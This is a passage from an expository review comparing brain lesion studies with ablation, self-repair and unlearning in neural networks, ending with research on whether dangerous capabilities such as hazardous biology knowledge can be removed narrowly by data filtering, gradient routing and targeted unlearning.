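Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it influences its effect along two or more causal paths. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter take this definition from work by Scheines. An electrode, for example, might reduce fluency both by stimulating the nucleus it targets and by spreading current to nearby tissue. The drop in fluency alone would not show how much each path contributed.

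A more precise method can sometimes remove the extra path, but in other cases no method can. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. As the leaves fold, certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Nobody can change the folding without changing at least one of these processes, because the folding consists of them. If every known way to change the folding also changes at least one of them, that is evidence that these processes are parts of the folding. The evidence is never conclusive, since someone may still find an exception.

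This criterion concerns how parts make up a whole, which philosophers still disagree about. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini write that the influential theory behind the criterion has been decisively criticized. But a similar test is useful for shared parts. If a more precise intervention changes A but not B, the earlier side effect came from the method. A shared part becomes more likely if increasingly precise interventions keep changing both.

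Several side effects shrink when the method is more precise. Laser ablation causes much less naming loss than open surgery, and better training data greatly reduced GradDiff's collateral loss in the unlearning experiment on the Challenger disaster. In both cases, most of the original loss was probably avoidable. The rest could come from shared parts or from a method that was still too imprecise.

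Interventions on neural networks can be more exact than brain surgery. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls an intervention atomic if it targets only one variable, such as the activation of a single unit. But switching off a polysemantic unit affects several features at once. The unit is a shared part, but the features may still have different directions across the whole layer, so an intervention along one direction could separate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns of a similar problem with steering, where a vector may activate an unintended feature correlated with the target.

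### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a perfectly precise lesion can suggest the wrong function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely, so the researchers could compare the conclusions from lesions with how it actually works. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

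Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 could be removed individually without affecting the games, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which many programs can use, so it would be misleading to call a transistor "the Donkey Kong transistor" because its removal stopped only that game.

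The lesion shows that Donkey Kong needs this transistor under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show what the transistor does, or that other games could run without it. If a lesion stops all three games, they all need that transistor, but they may have little else in common. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as an addition, instead of running a whole game. Brain researchers rarely have a task that isolates one operation.

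The proportions do not carry over to brains, which have more redundancy and can reorganise after damage, but the problem of interpretation applies to both brains and trained networks. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) switched off single units in a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy. Ablating one unit cut accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, while ablating another mainly affected the digit 1. Calling the second unit "the unit for 1" would be a mistake, because recognising a 1 also depended on the first unit.

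Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first unit represents features common to several digits, which is plausible because the ablation did not spread to neighbouring units. But they ablated units by setting their incoming weights to zero, which could also have removed a permissive input to the next layer. Fixing the unit at its average output would help distinguish these explanations. Another ablation lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a unit can hinder one task while supporting others.

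### Comparing brains and networks

It is much easier to run the necessary controls on a network than on a patient. The table compares the main interventions.

| | Deep brain stimulation | Surgical lesion | Knowledge editing and unlearning | Steering and ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A few millimetres of tissue, including passing fibres | The target, plus tissue on the way to it or close by | Exact control of which weights change, but effects spread through overlapping representations | Exact control of units or directions, which may still combine several features |
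| Reversibility | The current is reversible, the injury from surgery is not | None, though patients may recover | Complete if engineers keep the original weights | Complete |
| Adjustable dose | Yes, through the current, frequency and choice of contact | Surgeons can enlarge a lesion but not shrink it | Yes, through the size of the update or the amount of training | Steering strength is adjustable, and engineers can ablate more or fewer units |
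| Breadth of testing | A limited set of tests, which practice and fatigue can affect | The same, plus brief tests during some operations | Up to hundreds of thousands of questions | Dozens of behaviours over many thousands of answers |
| Adaptation afterwards | Continues for as long as the patient lives | Continues for as long as the patient lives | None without further training | None without further training |

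Engineers can also run a network on the same input with and without an intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same activations and output. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from the intervention. Clinicians can never test the same patient twice in exactly the same state.

The sizes of the side effects are not comparable, however, because clinical studies often report Cohen's d, which depends on how much patients differ from one another. The patients Pennings and colleagues studied lost an average of 2.3 words on the fluency test, or about 0.2 standard deviations. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 4.6 words, the same loss would be 0.5 standard deviations.

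The importance of a ten-point loss in accuracy can depend on the starting score. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25 percent. A drop from 60 to 50 percent therefore removes 29 percent of the accuracy above guessing, while a drop from 95 to 85 percent removes 14 percent.

Converting accuracy into standard deviations would not make it comparable to the fluency result. If each answer counts as 0 or 1, the drop from 60 to 50 percent is about 0.2 standard deviations. That is similar to the fluency result, but it is based on variation between questions rather than between patients. Dividing the collateral loss by the effect on the target doesn't provide a common scale either. In the same-domain tests by Su and colleagues, this ratio was about twice as high for perplexity as for accuracy.

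Comparisons within each system are more useful because they don't require a common unit for brains and networks. In either system, researchers can ask whether a side effect grows with the dose, shrinks with more precise targeting, or appears after a similar disturbance elsewhere.

Recovery over time is a less reliable guide because it means different things in brains and neural networks. If a side effect fades within days of a brain lesion, without practice, the lost region may have been only permissive. In a model with fixed weights, later layers cannot adjust, so losing a permissive input does the same damage on every run. Retraining can restore a network's performance, as it largely did when Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of the filters in one layer of an image classifier. But the network may have learned a new way to do the task, so its recovery is weak evidence that the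 missing filters were unimportant before.

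## Degeneracy: why a function can survive or return after its parts are removed

A function can survive or return in three ways after the part that performed it is removed. Another pathway may already have been performing the function too, so the loss makes little difference. A pathway that was idle or weak may take over at once. Or the function may disappear until other parts learn to perform it.

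The two immediate cases can produce the same output. Suppose an output unit takes the larger of two inputs, a and b. If both carry the signal, silencing a leaves the output unchanged because b still carries it. If a normally suppresses b, then b stays at zero until someone silences a, then rises to carry the signal. A researcher has to record b to tell the cases apart. Relearning takes longer and needs practice or further training. But slow recovery isn't proof of relearning, since a part that has merely lost an input can also recover over days, as the zebra finches' song circuit did.

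### Several routes in the brain

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argue that degeneracy exists at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. Neural circuits have a similar property. Paclet and Duprat describe a computer search through 20 million versions of a circuit in the crustacean stomach, some of which produced the same rhythm even though their connection strengths differed up to a hundredfold.

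Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, applied the idea to human abilities and explained why the usual methods miss it. When reading aloud, for example, a person can recognise a whole word or work out its sound from its spelling, and either method is enough for "cat". A brain scan of a healthy reader may show both systems active without revealing that either one alone would be enough. A patient who has lost one system may still read "cat" correctly, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the damaged region plays no part in reading. Price and Friston therefore recommend going back and forth between lesion studies and scans of both healthy people and patients. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, degeneracy means there may be no single area both necessary and sufficient for a given function.

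A harder test can show the difference between the routes. Spelling rules give the wrong pronunciation of "yacht", so a patient who relies on them will misread it.

### Recovery of language and movement

Many people lose some of their language (aphasia) after a stroke in the left hemisphere, and most partly recover. Some of the oldest evidence suggests that the right hemisphere can take over. Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, describe recovered patients who lost language again after a second stroke on the right, or temporarily when doctors anaesthetised the right hemisphere. These cases are informative because the right hemisphere stopped working, but they may not be typical.

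Slower damage seems to give the brain more time to adapt. *Transcranial brain stimulation (TMS and tDCS) for post-stroke aphasia rehabilitation* cites studies in which language had moved to the right hemisphere in patients with slow-growing tumours on the left. Children have also recovered much of their language after surgeons removed or disconnected an entire hemisphere.

Brain scans of stroke patients give weaker support. Wilson and Schneck reviewed 86 studies with 561 relevant analyses and found only modest, equivocal evidence that patients use the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language areas more than healthy people do. They found stronger evidence that patients with more activity in the left-hemisphere language areas had better language. Repeated scans gave no compelling evidence that the language network reorganises over time. Patients find language tasks difficult, so in many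 of the studies, extra activity in a region may reflect effort or mistakes rather than a new function for that region.

*Dynamic reorganization of task-related network interactions in post-stroke aphasia recovery*, a newer study that scanned patients repeatedly, did find changes. Early in recovery, the right inferior frontal gyrus increased activity in its left-hemisphere counterpart, and regions that support many kinds of demanding task also influenced the language areas. This suggests the right side can help the left without replacing it. But the conclusion depends on a model of how regions affect one another. Wilson and Schneck excluded two common types of these models because they think researchers don't yet know enough about which regions and connections to include.

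Some recovery may draw on a network's spare capacity rather than a different route. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* compares the brain to an engine that shuts down some of its cylinders when it doesn't need full power. A network could likewise save energy by keeping part of its capacity in reserve, then use that reserve after damage. If so, a patient might manage everyday conversation but struggle with harder tasks, for which even a healthy person would need the reserve.

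The clearest individual cases are hard to generalise from. *Diffusion Tensor Imaging Studies on Arcuate Fasciculus in Stroke Patients* describes a man whose scan showed complete injury to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking the language areas at the front and back of the brain. A week after his stroke he scored 12 on a language scale that runs to 100, but he recovered very well over two years of therapy. Another route may have replaced the bundle, or the scan may have missed surviving fibres. *Diffusion Tensor Tractography Studies on Recovery Mechanisms of Aphasia in Stroke Patients* reviewed 12 studies of this kind and concluded that the studies clearly demonstrated only one recovery mechanism, repair of the injured bundle.

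The same review lists other ways movement may return. The main motor pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord may recover, or tissue near the injury may take over. Signals may also cross from the other hemisphere or travel through the corticoreticulospinal tract, a separate pathway through the brainstem. This tract is the best candidate for degeneracy because it differs in structure from the pathway it replaces.

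### When recovery fails

Recovery should fail if damage reaches every route, or a part that all the routes share. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, tested related cases in a computer model whose task was to repeat a spoken word, one of five, using either a default system or a less practised alternative. The model switched to the alternative when the researchers completely disconnected the default system, but performed much worse over 1,000 trials when they partly damaged both.

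A total loss can therefore be less harmful than two partial ones. When both systems were unreliable, the model had difficulty identifying which to use. Sajid and colleagues also reduced the systems' ability to learn, which limited how much the alternative system could improve with practice. They built both systems into the model, so the result shows how recovery could fail but not how often it fails this way in patients.

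Henry Molaison's lasting amnesia after damage to both temporal lobes fits the general prediction, as does the recovery of the woman who lost only one hippocampus.

Recovery after a stroke also depends on the lesion's size and position and on how much white matter it destroys, according to *Neural Resources Supporting Language Production vs. Comprehension in Chronic Post-stroke Aphasia*. Larger lesions in the left hemisphere tend to go with more activity in the right, so that activity may be a sign of severe damage rather than successful compensation. Price (2005) similarly distinguishes reorganisation that sustains recovery from reorganisation that doesn't.

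### The Hydra effect in language models

A language model can compensate for damage within a single run, without changing its weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

Each layer of the model has an attention block and an MLP. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and has several units called heads. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated one block at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output for a different prompt. Each ablation used replacements from 15 other prompts, because a single replacement gave noisy results.

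They measured changes in the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. The model calculates the logits from the final state of the running record, so the researchers could measure a block's effect in two ways:

- The direct effect is the change when only this block's output changes and every other block's output stays fixed.
- The total effect is the change when the later blocks are free to respond.

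McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a block was smaller than the direct effect, because later blocks made up for part of the loss. If the removal had only disrupted the blocks that depend on it, the total effect would have been at least as large as the direct one.

To find out which ones, the researchers compared each later block's direct effect before and after an ablation. When they ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The other attention blocks hardly changed, but many late MLPs did. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the researchers ablated a block that raised it.

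In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Suppose a block adds 2 to the answer's logit. When it is removed, a later attention block might add an extra 0.6, and the MLPs might subtract 0.8 less. The logit then falls by 0.6 instead of 2. If the other logits stay the same, the odds of that answer fall by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 7.4 without compensation.

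In this example, only the attention block's extra 0.6 comes from another part taking over. The MLPs compensate by suppressing the answer less, which doesn't require a second copy of the fact. Attention contributed more of the compensation when the ablation was in an early layer, while at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs. The 70 percent figure therefore overstates how much of the function other parts can take over.

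Researchers had suggested that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training method that switches off parts at random. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would favour models that can cope with the loss.

### Self-repair is partial and noisy

Factual prompts and whole blocks are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary training text, with 1 million tokens for many of the models. They calculated

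self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct next token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. The amount restored also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, so no fixed percentage describes it. Sometimes the rest of the model restored almost nothing, and sometimes it overcorrected, so the prediction was better without the head.

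Part of the repair has an even simpler cause than the thermostat effect. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the running record by a number S that is proportional to the record's length as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the record shorter, so S falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains is amplified. For a head with no later blocks to respond to its removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

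Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale restores more than half the loss, even though no other part changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

Both studies used models that are small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect could differ in the largest current models. But ablations are hard to interpret more generally, because a small total effect may mean either that the part contributes little or that the rest of the model compensated for its removal.

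### Removed concepts return in shared neurons

Further training allows a different kind of recovery. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in three small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the model on the labelling task.

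The table shows the models' F1 scores, which combine how many names a model finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons removed | Before removal | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
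| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability after the removal and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22 percent. After retraining, the last layer's share was 9 percent, and an earlier layer had the largest, at 20 percent.

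The neurons that took on place names tended to have responded to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it responded most to "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". It had become polysemantic, or at least more so, combining part of its old role with a new one.

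Compensation can therefore create new shared parts. If an engineer switched off this neuron to remove place names a second time, the model would also lose some of its response to "Bronze". Each round of removal and retraining could make the next more damaging, although Lo and colleagues did not test a second removal.

The link between old and new roles is uncertain. The researchers judged similarity from the five words that activated each neuron most, and they warn against drawing a firm connection because the results varied so widely. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the place-name neurons, so the ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most for the task. After retraining without the place-name neurons, the model also scored higher than it had at the start. It had evidently not finished learning the task before the removal, so some of its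 later improvement was ordinary learning rather than recovery.

### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Many models regain unlearned knowledge after some further training. DistilBERT recovered in a similar way, but possibly from a different starting point. Lo and colleagues disabled the chosen neurons by setting their weights to zero, whereas most unlearning methods make small changes to many weights and may leave the knowledge in place.

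Compression can partly reverse unlearning. To save memory, companies often round each of a model's weights to one of a few values. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested methods for unlearning hazardous biology on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and then rounded its weights. With the methods that had caused substantial forgetting, accuracy on the removed topic rose again by up to 5 to 7 percentage points. Unlearning had changed individual weights by amounts 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap between the rounded values, so rounding undid many of the changes.

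Rounding a model's weights adds no knowledge of biology, so whatever came back must have survived in the weights. This part of the recovery therefore didn't come from relearning or from a new route replacing the old one. However, a rise of 5 to 7 points is modest, and it doesn't show what happened to the rest of the knowledge. Methods whose effects survived compression had often changed little to begin with. Across 94 experiments, preference-based and null-space methods lowered accuracy on the removed topic by an average of only 1.6 points.

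Sadhu and colleagues also propose a way to check for erasure directly. They first estimate how much each connection in the original model contributes to the unwanted answers, and select the set of connections that contribute most, called a circuit. After unlearning, they estimate the contributions again and calculate

CAD = Σ|s − s′| / Σ|s|,

where s is a connection's contribution before unlearning, s′ is its contribution afterwards, and the sums cover every connection in the circuit. CAD stands for circuit attribution divergence. If three connections contribute 4, 3 and 1 before unlearning and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 afterwards, CAD is 7.2/8 = 0.9. A value near 0 means that the circuit still works and something later in the model is blocking its output. Sadhu and colleagues expect such a model to regain the knowledge easily.

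A high value is harder to interpret, because general damage can also raise CAD. In one test, a random circuit of the same size scored 0.74, compared with 1.14 for the identified circuit. The measure also covers only the original circuit, so it can't reveal a second route elsewhere. Price and Friston's problem with brain lesions applies here too, because finding that one route is gone doesn't show whether another remains.

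Distinguishing degeneracy from incomplete erasure would take at least two more measurements. First, an engineer could retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. The facts should be harmless and arbitrary, such as invented dates, so that the model can't infer one from another. If the untrained facts also return, they must have survived somewhere in the model. The engineer could then switch off the original circuit in the recovered model to see whether the knowledge depends on it.

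| Explanation for the return | Original circuit after unlearning | Facts left out of the retraining | Switching off the original circuit after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was blocked but not erased | Mostly intact | Return | Removes the knowledge again |
| A surviving second route took over | Dismantled | Return | Has little effect |
| The model relearned the facts | Dismantled | Do not return | Has little effect, unless the same parts relearned them |

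Real results may be mixed, since a model could keep some facts and relearn others. Self-repair could also hide the effect of switching off the circuit, so the engineer would need to record how later layers respond. If the circuit also serves other functions, switching it off could make the model fail for reasons unrelated to those facts.

For many existing methods, incomplete erasure better explains why knowledge survives or returns than degeneracy does. Compression alone restores some of the knowledge, and Peleg and colleagues could still get most of the facts about the Challenger disaster from the RMU model they tested by asking indirectly. Degeneracy may become the main obstacle only once a method reliably dismantles the original circuit.

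## Can a dangerous capability be removed narrowly?

Removing a dangerous capability narrowly means leaving closely related benign abilities intact. A method that completely dismantled the circuit behind the capability could still do too much damage to be useful. Narrow removal is hardest for dual-use knowledge, which serves both benign and harmful ends. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless knowledge, and calls this an inherent limitation of unlearning. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) states that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

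### What could make narrow removal difficult

A dangerous capability might consist entirely of benign knowledge. For example, a model that understands ordinary programming might work out how to attack a program without having learned anything specific about attacks. Narrow removal would then be impossible in any model, because there would be no separate dangerous knowledge to remove. One counterexample would refute this claim for a given capability: a model that has the benign knowledge and is capable enough to combine it, but still cannot do the dangerous task.

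Alternatively, the capability might depend on knowledge that harmless tasks don't need, but a trained model might store that knowledge in the same weights as related harmless knowledge. Superposition makes this plausible. To refute the claim that such mixing is unavoidable, researchers would need to train a comparable model that keeps the two apart, then show that deleting the dangerous knowledge leaves the harmless knowledge intact. Even then, ordinary models might still mix the two, so the remedy would be to train new models differently.

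The most hopeful claim is that existing models already keep dangerous knowledge partly separate from nearby abilities, but present methods are too imprecise to take advantage of this. If so, more precise methods will remove the same amount of dangerous knowledge with less damage to those abilities. If the damage stayed the same, the claim would be wrong.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same capability. Part of it might follow from general knowledge, while the rest depends on a few specialised facts.

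### An example with three routes

Suppose a model has three routes to a dangerous capability, and any one of them is enough. Each route also serves two benign functions that don't use the other routes. Disabling one route could damage up to two benign functions, and disabling two could damage up to four, but the capability would remain. To remove it, an engineer would have to disable all three routes, which could damage up to six benign functions.

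Six is an upper limit. If the same two benign functions used all three routes, at most two could be damaged. A benign function might also have another route of its own and so survive, because degeneracy protects useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

Now suppose that each route consists of several parts in sequence, and that the benign functions use every part except the last. The engineer can then remove the dangerous capability by disabling the last part of each of the three routes, without harming any benign function. Having more routes would make the removal more work but would not increase the damage.

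The dispute is therefore largely about whether a dangerous capability has parts that benign capabilities don't use. If the capability consists of benign knowledge, it has no such parts. If the model stores everything together, some knowledge is specific to the capability, but no separate set of weights holds it. If methods are imprecise, the dedicated parts exist, but engineers are disabling shared ones instead. Even then, the dedicated parts could be difficult to find, because self-repair can hide the effect of disabling one.

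### Is the capability made of benign knowledge?

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which draws on many pieces of knowledge. They argue that a model that has unlearned one method of making a chemical could reconstruct that method from the chemistry it retains, or find another. Their paper is a review and an argument, without new experiments. If they are right, though, keeping hazardous documents out of a model's training data should not be enough to prevent a dangerous capability, because the model could build it from the remaining data.

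In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous biology out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used the same filter in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

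The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, only slightly better than the 46 percent scored by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore prepared two harder versions. One excludes questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other, called a cloze test, never shows the model the options side by side, and the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each answer.

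The filtered models scored no better than chance on the cloze test. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects the activations for hazardous text, lowered multiple-choice scores further. The filtered models showed no measurable loss on 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

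The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times as much as models treated with existing unlearning methods withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models should have regained the knowledge much sooner if the remaining biology had been nearly enough to rebuild it.

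This is good evidence that a model can't reconstruct certain facts from general biology. But WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, including the results of particular experiments, many of which nobody could deduce from a textbook. A capability that depends more on reasoning might be easier to rebuild. The models were also weak by design, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on WMDP. A larger model might be better at combining what it has learned.

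The filtered models were also missing a lot of benign knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44 percent when it finds 98 percent of its targets, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A counterexample to the argument by Barez and colleagues would need a filtered model whose training data still included those harmless documents.

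O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, in one version by filling them with high-school cell biology, and trained filtered models on the rewritten documents. They expected scores on hazardous biology to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. This is more likely than the false documents teaching the models correct facts, so the higher scores are probably not a sign of recombination.

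#### What the filtering results leave out

To check that benign biology knowledge was intact, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. That was reasonable for a test of general biology, but whether removal is narrow depends on performance in exactly these subjects. The results show that a model can lack hazardous facts without a general loss of ability, but not whether it could still help someone who studies vaccines.

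The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone supplied. In another test, the researchers asked 1,000 questions, each with and without a paper's abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the abstract.

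This supports part of Barez and colleagues' argument. The capability has a specialised component, which filtering can remove, and a general one, including reading and reasoning, which nobody would want to remove. The balance between the two probably varies by capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity, where earlier attempts had mixed results. On that view, the skills for a software attack that relies mainly on ordinary programming would be harder to filter out than knowledge of an unusual laboratory method.

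### Does a model have to store the two together?

Filtering keeps a model from learning the unwanted knowledge. Gradient routing lets the model learn it but is meant to confine it to a region that engineers can later delete. If this works, dangerous and benign knowledge need not share weights.

During ordinary training, the error on each token sends a gradient back through the whole network, and any weight may change. Gradient routing blocks some of those paths for chosen tokens. If a is an activation, the network uses

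a′ = ma + (1 − m)stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. Whatever the mask m is, a′ equals a, so the model's output does not change. But the gradient that flows back through a is multiplied by m. If m is 0, the token can't alter the weights behind that activation, and if m is 1, it trains them as usual.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology and routed their gradients to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those units, then trained the model for 32 steps on general educational text to repair the damage, and for 20 steps on two hazardous-biology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. The table shows how far the model's prediction loss rose above its original level. The last column uses the step with the lowest loss on hazardous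 biology.

| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, not counting the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General educational text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise of 0.182 on hazardous biology increases perplexity by about 20 percent (e^0.182 ≈ 1.20), and the rise of 0.032 on general text increases it by about 3 percent. The second row shows that the model lost more than the ability to predict the 20 chosen tokens.

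Immediately after the deletion, however, performance had dropped more on general text than on the target. The rest of the network had evidently come to rely on the deleted units. A few steps of training repaired most of the damage, so the units' role in general text may have been largely permissive, like that of the region Nif in an adult zebra finch.

The experiment provides little evidence about benign virology. The researchers compared hazardous biology only with general text, and the 20 tokens included "antibodies", "vaccine", "tumor" and "cell", which any immunologist needs. The deleted units could have contained both hazardous and harmless virology.

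Another of their experiments supports this. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the running record. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once a region has features for a topic, the model uses them for related text too, so training is less likely to produce the same features elsewhere.

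Absorption helps when some hazardous text is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. Filtering was the most robust method when every such story had a label, but routing removed more when some labels were missing. But absorption could also draw in harmless related material, and performance on the other stories got worse as the researchers routed more data.

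#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version of gradient routing that disrupts the rest of the model less. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

When training on articles labelled as biology, the researchers updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the remaining articles, they set the reserved weights to zero while the model made its predictions, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on all other articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

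They compared this with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because they contain some biology. All three methods used the same imperfect labels from Wikipedia's classification service.

Selective masking removed the most biology, as measured by the final loss on biology articles. Its loss on neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filters, so the model kept more medicine and chemistry than under the strict filter but learned less biology from articles on those subjects than under the weak one. It performed slightly worse on general topics, where an ordinary model would have needed 5 or 6 percent less computing to reach the same level.

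The removal was also fairly durable. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the one treated with masking took 350 steps to return to the level of an unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, while the weakly filtered model took 325 and the model unlearned with RMU took only 50.

These results suggest that related subjects don't have to share the same weights. But storing them separately can't prevent every loss. Even the weak filter, which kept all the medicine and chemistry articles, left the model worse at those subjects than a model trained on unfiltered data. Learning biology evidently helps a model predict text about medicine, so some of the damage comes from losing that knowledge and would occur wherever the model stored it.

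Separating capabilities might become easier as models grow. In models trained on stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish while leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled. In the largest model, the part of the network that was kept was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or about 0.7 percent as many. This percentage was higher in smaller models. However, the models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and two languages are much easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless uses of virology.

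Both studies used small models and measured prediction loss instead of performance on practical tasks. Their targets were also broad, and removing all of biology while keeping chemistry is a different problem from removing hazardous virology while keeping the virology that doctors use. A fair test of narrow removal would reserve weights for hazardous virology alone, remove them, and then ask the model ordinary virology questions.

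### Are present methods just imprecise?

Changing the weights of a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one, so it matters whether better unlearning could be enough. The unlearning experiment on the Challenger disaster showed that imprecise unlearning causes some of the damage, but a single event is much easier to separate from other knowledge than dual-use knowledge is.

In the October 2026 preprint *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti tried a more difficult case, attacks on computer systems. The method uses pairs of similar questions, one hazardous and one benign. The benign question might ask how to check that a security patch works, and the hazardous one how to exploit the flaw.

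The method records the activations that the benign questions produce at the input to a layer and finds the directions that account for 95 percent of their squared length. It protects these directions by restricting each weight change to directions perpendicular to them. AlphaEdit protects existing facts in much the same way, but Ronchetti chose benign examples as close as possible to the target.

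#### Is there enough room?

The method can only change directions that benign questions leave largely unused. In four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, Ronchetti found that benign activity took up on average only 8 percent of the dimensions in the attention outputs of the last quarter of the layers.

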